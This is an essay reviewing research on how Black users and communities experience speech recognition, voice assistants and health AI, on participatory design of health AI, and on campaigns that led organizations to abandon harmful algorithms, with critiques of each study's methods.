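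A speech recognition system can treat racial groups less equally and still be more accurate for Black speakers. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and white speakers, about 10.3% and 9.4%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, but it got fewer of the Black speakers' words wrong than Whisper did. A Black user who needs to name a medicine is therefore better off with Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both the gap and each group's error rate.

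Inclusion and representation can also conflict. An assistant that understood African American English perfectly but always responded in standard English would include the dialect's speakers without representing them. If it responded in the dialect, some people might feel at home and others might hear a caricature. Brewer and colleagues asked whether researchers can model cultural representation with large language models. A model can imitate a dialect, but somebody has to decide which version it imitates, and older speakers may not want to hear younger speakers' slang.

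A later study of a more specific product had similar results. Green, Polite and Hung (2025), in *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants*, asked 26 Black older adults for feedback on an early design for a medical recovery program in which a voice assistant would guide patients at home after a serious illness. Their responses pointed to a need for Black cultural representation in the assistant's accent, the media it used and race-specific medical advice.

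That last request closely resembles the questions about target numbers that Harrington's participants asked the Google Home. Participants in 2022 believed that healthy ranges often differ for Black Americans, but an assistant should give a different number only where there is good medical evidence for one. Otherwise it could tell a patient what she expects to hear and leave her with the wrong target.

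Participants in the 2025 study were also reluctant to use the program themselves, partly because of privacy concerns and the stigma of aging and disability. They saw more value in it for people who had no caregiver. This use is plausible, but those patients would be the least able to turn the program down, and nobody at home would notice when it misheard them.

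## Participation in the design of AI

Most participants in the voice and chatbot studies responded to a product that someone else had decided to build. Participatory AI involves the people an AI system affects in decisions about building, using and governing it. The term covers activities as different as checking training data online for a small fee and meeting for months to decide whether a local clinic should use AI at all.

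Harrington's recent work applies this idea to health AI, the systems that doctors use in medical care or that people use to look after their own health. She and two fellow researchers at Google, Andrea Parker and Laura Vardoulakis, published a review of earlier projects in 2025 and a study based on their own workshops in 2026.

### Eight gaps and a claim about agendas

Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, looked for research in which people outside the research team had helped to design health AI. They searched a large library of computing papers and screened 167 articles. Only 14 covered both health equity and collaborative design, so they added 11 related papers and read more widely as they went. They assessed this work using a public health framework that traces unequal health to "upstream" causes, such as housing,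 laws and discrimination, as well as to individual behavior. They identified eight gaps and offered eight strategies to address them.

| Gap | What earlier projects tended to neglect | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream design; community-level approaches | Social causes of poor health; groups who share a place, culture or identity | Center design on communities; involve them at every level, from data to policy |
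| Prior knowledge | What participants already know about AI and health, and what they still need to learn | Co-learning, in which researchers and participants teach each other |
| Power | Who controls health AI, and whose interests conflict | Discuss who makes the decisions and how communities can influence them |
| Flourishing | Goals beyond treating disease, such as purpose and financial security | Design for a good life as well as for survival |
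| Emotion | How people feel about their care and about racial bias | Ask whether AI should deal with emotion, and within what limits |
| Relationalism | The effect of family, friends and neighbors on health | Use group methods, and design for relationships |
| Longitudinal design | Involvement beyond a single session | Work together over a long period, on the community's terms |

In their boldest strategy, Parker and colleagues divide design into three levels. They place datasets and models at the low level, an application's aims and features at the middle level, and priorities, risks and safeguards for the whole field at the high level. They want communities to help set agendas and policies for health AI as well as supply data for it.

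Suppose a company is developing software that detects pain from a patient's face. At the low level, participants could ask for more Black faces in the training data, and at the middle level they could help decide what the nurse sees on the screen. But they would need a say at the high level to argue that hospitals shouldn't use cameras to judge pain. Someone who joins to label photographs is probably too late to make that argument. Parker and colleagues insist that a community may reject AI at any point.

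A later paper that Harrington co-wrote, *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that public priorities differ from researchers'. It compared 91 research papers with 28 news articles, opinion pieces, think-tank reports and similar texts. The researchers concentrated on technical ways to detect bias and traced harm no further than the dataset, while the public writers blamed historical and systemic forces. However, journalists and think tanks don't necessarily want what residents want, and an opinion writer has more room to discuss history than someone reporting a test of a model.

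The 2025 review is more convincing about what computing researchers have neglected than about what would work. Only two of the nine studies that collected evidence on health equity from people brought participants together in groups. Public health researchers have worked with communities for much longer, as Parker and colleagues point out, but a computing library holds little of that research. The strategies are also untested as a set, and the reviewers knew of no instrument for measuring whether an AI design project advances health equity.

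Participants need to understand AI to say much about how to design it, but in co-learning, whoever teaches them can influence what they ask for. This is a particular concern when the teacher works for a company that develops AI.

### *Promise or Peril?*

Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington used several of the strategies in *Promise or Peril?*, a study of what Black adults thought AI could do for their health and for racial health equity. Vardoulakis's website lists the paper as a best paper at CHI 2026, a major HCI conference.

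Parker and colleagues recruited from a pool of people who had agreed to let Google contact them about research. Of the 147 who responded, 47 were eligible. The researchers invited 18 of them, chosen to vary in age, gender, sexual orientation, healthcare experience and familiarity with AI. In June and July 2024, all 18 completed a survey and 16 attended workshops in a southeastern US city, in groups of four to six for up to three hours at a time.

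In the first workshop, the researchers explained health equity and machine learning and discussed how bias gets into AI. They showed videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that detects pain from facial expressions. In the second, about two weeks later, participants saw the group's combined survey answers and put stickers on results that encouraged, concerned, surprised or confused them. A third workshop covered topics including how best to involve communities in designing health AI.

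The survey repeated questions from national polls, so the researchers could set the answers side by side.

| Answer | Workshop group | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI in health will lead to better outcomes for patients | 61% | 38% |
| AI will probably or definitely reduce racial bias in care | 78% | 44% |
| AI in health may move too fast, before people understand the risks | 61% | 75% |
| I would want AI used in my own skin cancer screening | 83% | 65% |
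| Racial bias in health care is a major problem | 83% | 35% |
| Strongly agree that society must do more to give everyone a fair chance at health | 100% | 41% |

These differences are weak evidence about Black Americans in general. The study had 18 participants, so 61% is 11 people, and Parker and colleagues made no statistical comparison. The national answers date from 2022, except those in the last row, which date from 2018, and many more people had tried AI chatbots by mid-2024. Participants also had to be interested in racial equity in health, so their unanimous last answer is unsurprising.

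The same group saw a great deal of racism in health care and expected a lot from AI. The workshops help explain why, since even a flawed machine may look like an improvement to patients whose doctors didn't believe them. One man described leaving home in an ambulance because he couldn't move his leg. Doctors asked if he was faking until scans showed a damaged disc in his back, and he waited about four hours for pain medicine.

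Another man thought he would have a better chance with AI than with a white doctor, because a system wouldn't "naturally discriminate" against him. A third wanted "something to check the doc". One woman said she would feel more comfortable if AI followed up to see whether a patient had received the right care. Participants also thought a chatbot could support people between therapy sessions, or help those too ashamed to ask another person.

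Others expected AI to repeat the bias. "We don't need the machine to feel the same way about us," one woman said. The woman who liked the idea of a follow-up doubted the pain-detection software, because medical staff would still decide whether to give the medicine. A healthcare worker said that colleagues were so excited about AI making colonoscopies more efficient that they weren't talking enough about misdiagnosis. Another participant predicted that people her age would suspect that a mental health app would let a therapist read their messages or get them "locked up".

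### AI as armor

Parker and colleagues describe the hoped-for second opinion from AI as "armor" that would shield Black patients from biased care. This aim differs from the usual goals of health AI, accuracy and efficiency, because a hospital could become more efficient without treating anyone more fairly.

How well the software protects patients depends partly on who controls it. If a hospital buys it, the hospital decides whether patients see the second opinion and whether a doctor has to respond to it. A patient who has the software on her own phone still has to persuade a doctor who may already disbelieve her.

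To give a useful second opinion, the AI would also have to avoid the doctor's mistakes. Parker and colleagues cite a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of an algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past care as a measure of need, and it missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because they had poor access to care and so less had been spent on them.

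Parker and colleagues also distinguished between participants' fears of intended harm, by people who use AI maliciously, and of unintended harm, by well-meaning people such as the developers of a chatbot that misses signs of distress. The researchers recommend legal and technical safeguards against both. Some participants thought harm was inevitable because flawed humans make AI, and the researchers ask whether, in that case, anyone should create the technology at all.

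The question is reasonable, but human fallibility isn't enough to answer it, because doctors are fallible too and the same argument would rule out medicine along with AI. The answer depends on whether a particular tool does more harm than the care people would otherwise get, and Parker and colleagues do say that developers should weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

Their idea of "harmful reliance" is more useful in practice. It refers to disadvantaged groups using a tool more than others do because wealthier people can see a professional, when the tool damages well-being and works less well than ordinary care. A company might consider heavy use of a therapy chatbot in Black neighborhoods a success. Under this definition, the company would first have to find out whether users were getting better and whether they had wanted a human therapist. Using a chatbot that was worse than a therapist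 but better than nothing would not count as harmful reliance, though access would still be unequal.

The researchers considered the objection that participants were hopeful because they didn't know enough about AI. They accepted that longer co-learning might change some minds, but argued that dismissing the hope would put scholars' views above everyone else's. They suggested treating a proposal as a sign of the future a person wants as well as a product to build. This works well for goals, but whether AI discriminates less than doctors is a factual question, which researchers can test while respecting a participant's reasons for believing that it does.

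### Who was missing from the workshops

All the participants came from one metropolitan area. All but one had used AI, four worked in health care, and none was over 64, although much of Harrington's earlier research had focused on older adults. People who distrust Google are unlikely to join its volunteer pool, and those who did join may have been polite about AI in front of Google's researchers. Both effects would make the participants seem more hopeful about AI than their neighbors.

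Parker and colleagues argued that they had heard most of the ideas there were to hear by the fifth of the six sessions they analyzed. By then, 84% of their codes (labels for ideas in the transcripts) had appeared, including every code that came up in at least two sessions. Neither result is strong evidence for this, because the last session still supplied 16% of the codes, roughly the share one would expect if every session added new ideas at the same rate, and any code that comes up in two of six sessions must have appeared by the fifth.

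*Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026), a study that Harrington wasn't involved in, covers a different group. The researchers interviewed Black older adults with low incomes and diabetes in two publicly subsidized apartment buildings in a Southern city. Their team had worked with the buildings for several years. They define medical mistrust as the belief that healthcare providers or institutions are acting against one's best interest. For example, a patient who suspects that a doctor recommends surgery for the money has medical mistrust even if she thinks the doctor is an excellent surgeon.

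In the interviews, residents were skeptical of doctors' financial motives and questioned the intentions behind health AI. They also weighed professional credentials against what they felt in their own bodies. Almost all of them were children when American hospitals were still legally segregated.

In both studies, mistrust of doctors could lead people to use technology as well as avoid it. Baseman and colleagues noticed during their wider project that mistrust sometimes led residents to use tools for managing their own health more often, though the residents also distrusted the institutions behind the tools. One of the Google participants similarly said that Black people may be more willing to trust a "faceless, nameless" system than white providers. Designers therefore can't assume that people who avoid doctors will also avoid AI, or that people who use an app trust the company that made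 it.

Baseman and colleagues regard mistrust as a rational form of protection and don't think designers should set out to reduce it. Their example is software that recognizes diabetic foot ulcers. It appears to work less well for people of color, so a patient who doubts a reassuring result may be safer. But mistrust can also do harm, and they mention its link to hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines. Telling patients how accurate a tool is for people like them would help both those whose mistrust protects them and those whose mistrust harms them.

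### Testing AI systems and abandoning them

People can also take part by testing a system that already exists. In a study listed on Google Research's profile of Harrington, 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs evaluated text-to-image AI, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The participants chose the topics and wrote and edited their own prompts, as they would in everyday use, whereas researchers often run such evaluations themselves and show participants only the finished images. Rewording prompts, a commonly proposed remedy for misrepresentation, did little to improve how the images showed disabled people. Participants also found harms that involved race and class as well as disability, and described how making such images affected them. Newer image generators may respond better to rewording, but the method should remain useful because people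 who choose their own subjects can find problems that a researcher's list would miss.

At Carnegie Mellon, Harrington worked with Nari Johnson, Motahhare Eslami and others to study how people get organizations to stop using an algorithm. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi et al., 2024) analyzes 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organizations had abandoned 24 of these algorithms. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, which the researchers call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Organizations abandoned consumer products faster than governments abandoned systems they used on people who often didn't know about them. The National Eating Disorders Association dropped its chatbot Tessa after activists posted its harmful advice on social media. Algorithms were harder to remove when other systems depended on them, and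 court cases took years. Lawyers for Medicaid recipients in Idaho spent 2,000 hours fighting an algorithm that cut home care. Vendors that lost one city's contract often kept selling the same product elsewhere.

Most organizations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and press coverage was often a turning point. The study may exaggerate the effect of publicity, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation. Their sample wouldn't include a company that quietly cancels a project after an internal complaint. They also acknowledge that organizations may have had unstated reasons, such as money.

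### Participation inside a company

The three researchers behind *Promise or Peril?* all work for Google, which develops AI. One question for the CHI panel that Harrington co-organized and was due to moderate in April 2026 was whether participation inside such a company can serve social justice. In their outline, Lupetti and colleagues also asked whether companies could make systematic use of grassroots projects, and how to keep participation from being just for show. They left these questions open for the panel to discuss, so Harrington's position isn't clear from the outline.

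It contains much of the case against corporate participation. Lupetti and colleagues follow Mona Sloane and others in distinguishing participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labeling data, often for little or no pay. In consultation, designers hold a workshop to learn what a group needs but make the decisions themselves. Participation as justice, which is rare, involves long partnerships that address the causes of harm.

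Companies have strong reasons to stop at consultation. They need to make money, and may have decided a product's purpose before inviting anyone to take part. They also want AI models that work everywhere, but a workshop produces knowledge about particular people in a particular place. Harrington had objected to short-term, extractive workshops in 2019, when she was studying university research.

Her papers with Parker and Vardoulakis support community participation in AI design at companies. In the 2025 review, they acknowledge that companies are motivated by efficiency and have a history of extractive dealings with communities, but argue that participation is especially necessary in industry because much of the innovation in AI happens there. Residents advising a university may have excellent ideas about a model that the university can't change. Parker and colleagues recommend standing community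 boards that learn about AI over months or years, and argue that early advice costs less than fixing a product later. In *Promise or Peril?*, they call collaboration between companies, communities, healthcare organizations and universities vital for improving models that billions of people use.

The argument about cost is persuasive for faults that a company already wants to fix. A speech recognizer that mishears Black customers is a worse product, and a community board could help improve it. The argument is much weaker if the board objects to something profitable, because taking its advice would cost the company money.

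*Promise or Peril?* seems closer to consultation than to justice. Participants spoke freely over several meetings, and the researchers took their hopes and objections seriously. But Parker and colleagues don't report any decision about a Google product that depended on what participants said, and they leave applying the findings to models for later work.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that complaints companies handled in private were less likely to lead to a remedy or to the algorithm's abandonment than those that became public. Technology companies typically require their partners to sign nondisclosure agreements, which Parker and colleagues recognize can conflict with the values of nonprofits. An agreement that keeps participants from publishing their objections would also take away one of the few forms of pressure that seem to work. To give participants more power, a company could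 let them speak publicly and tell them before the first meeting which decisions they can change.
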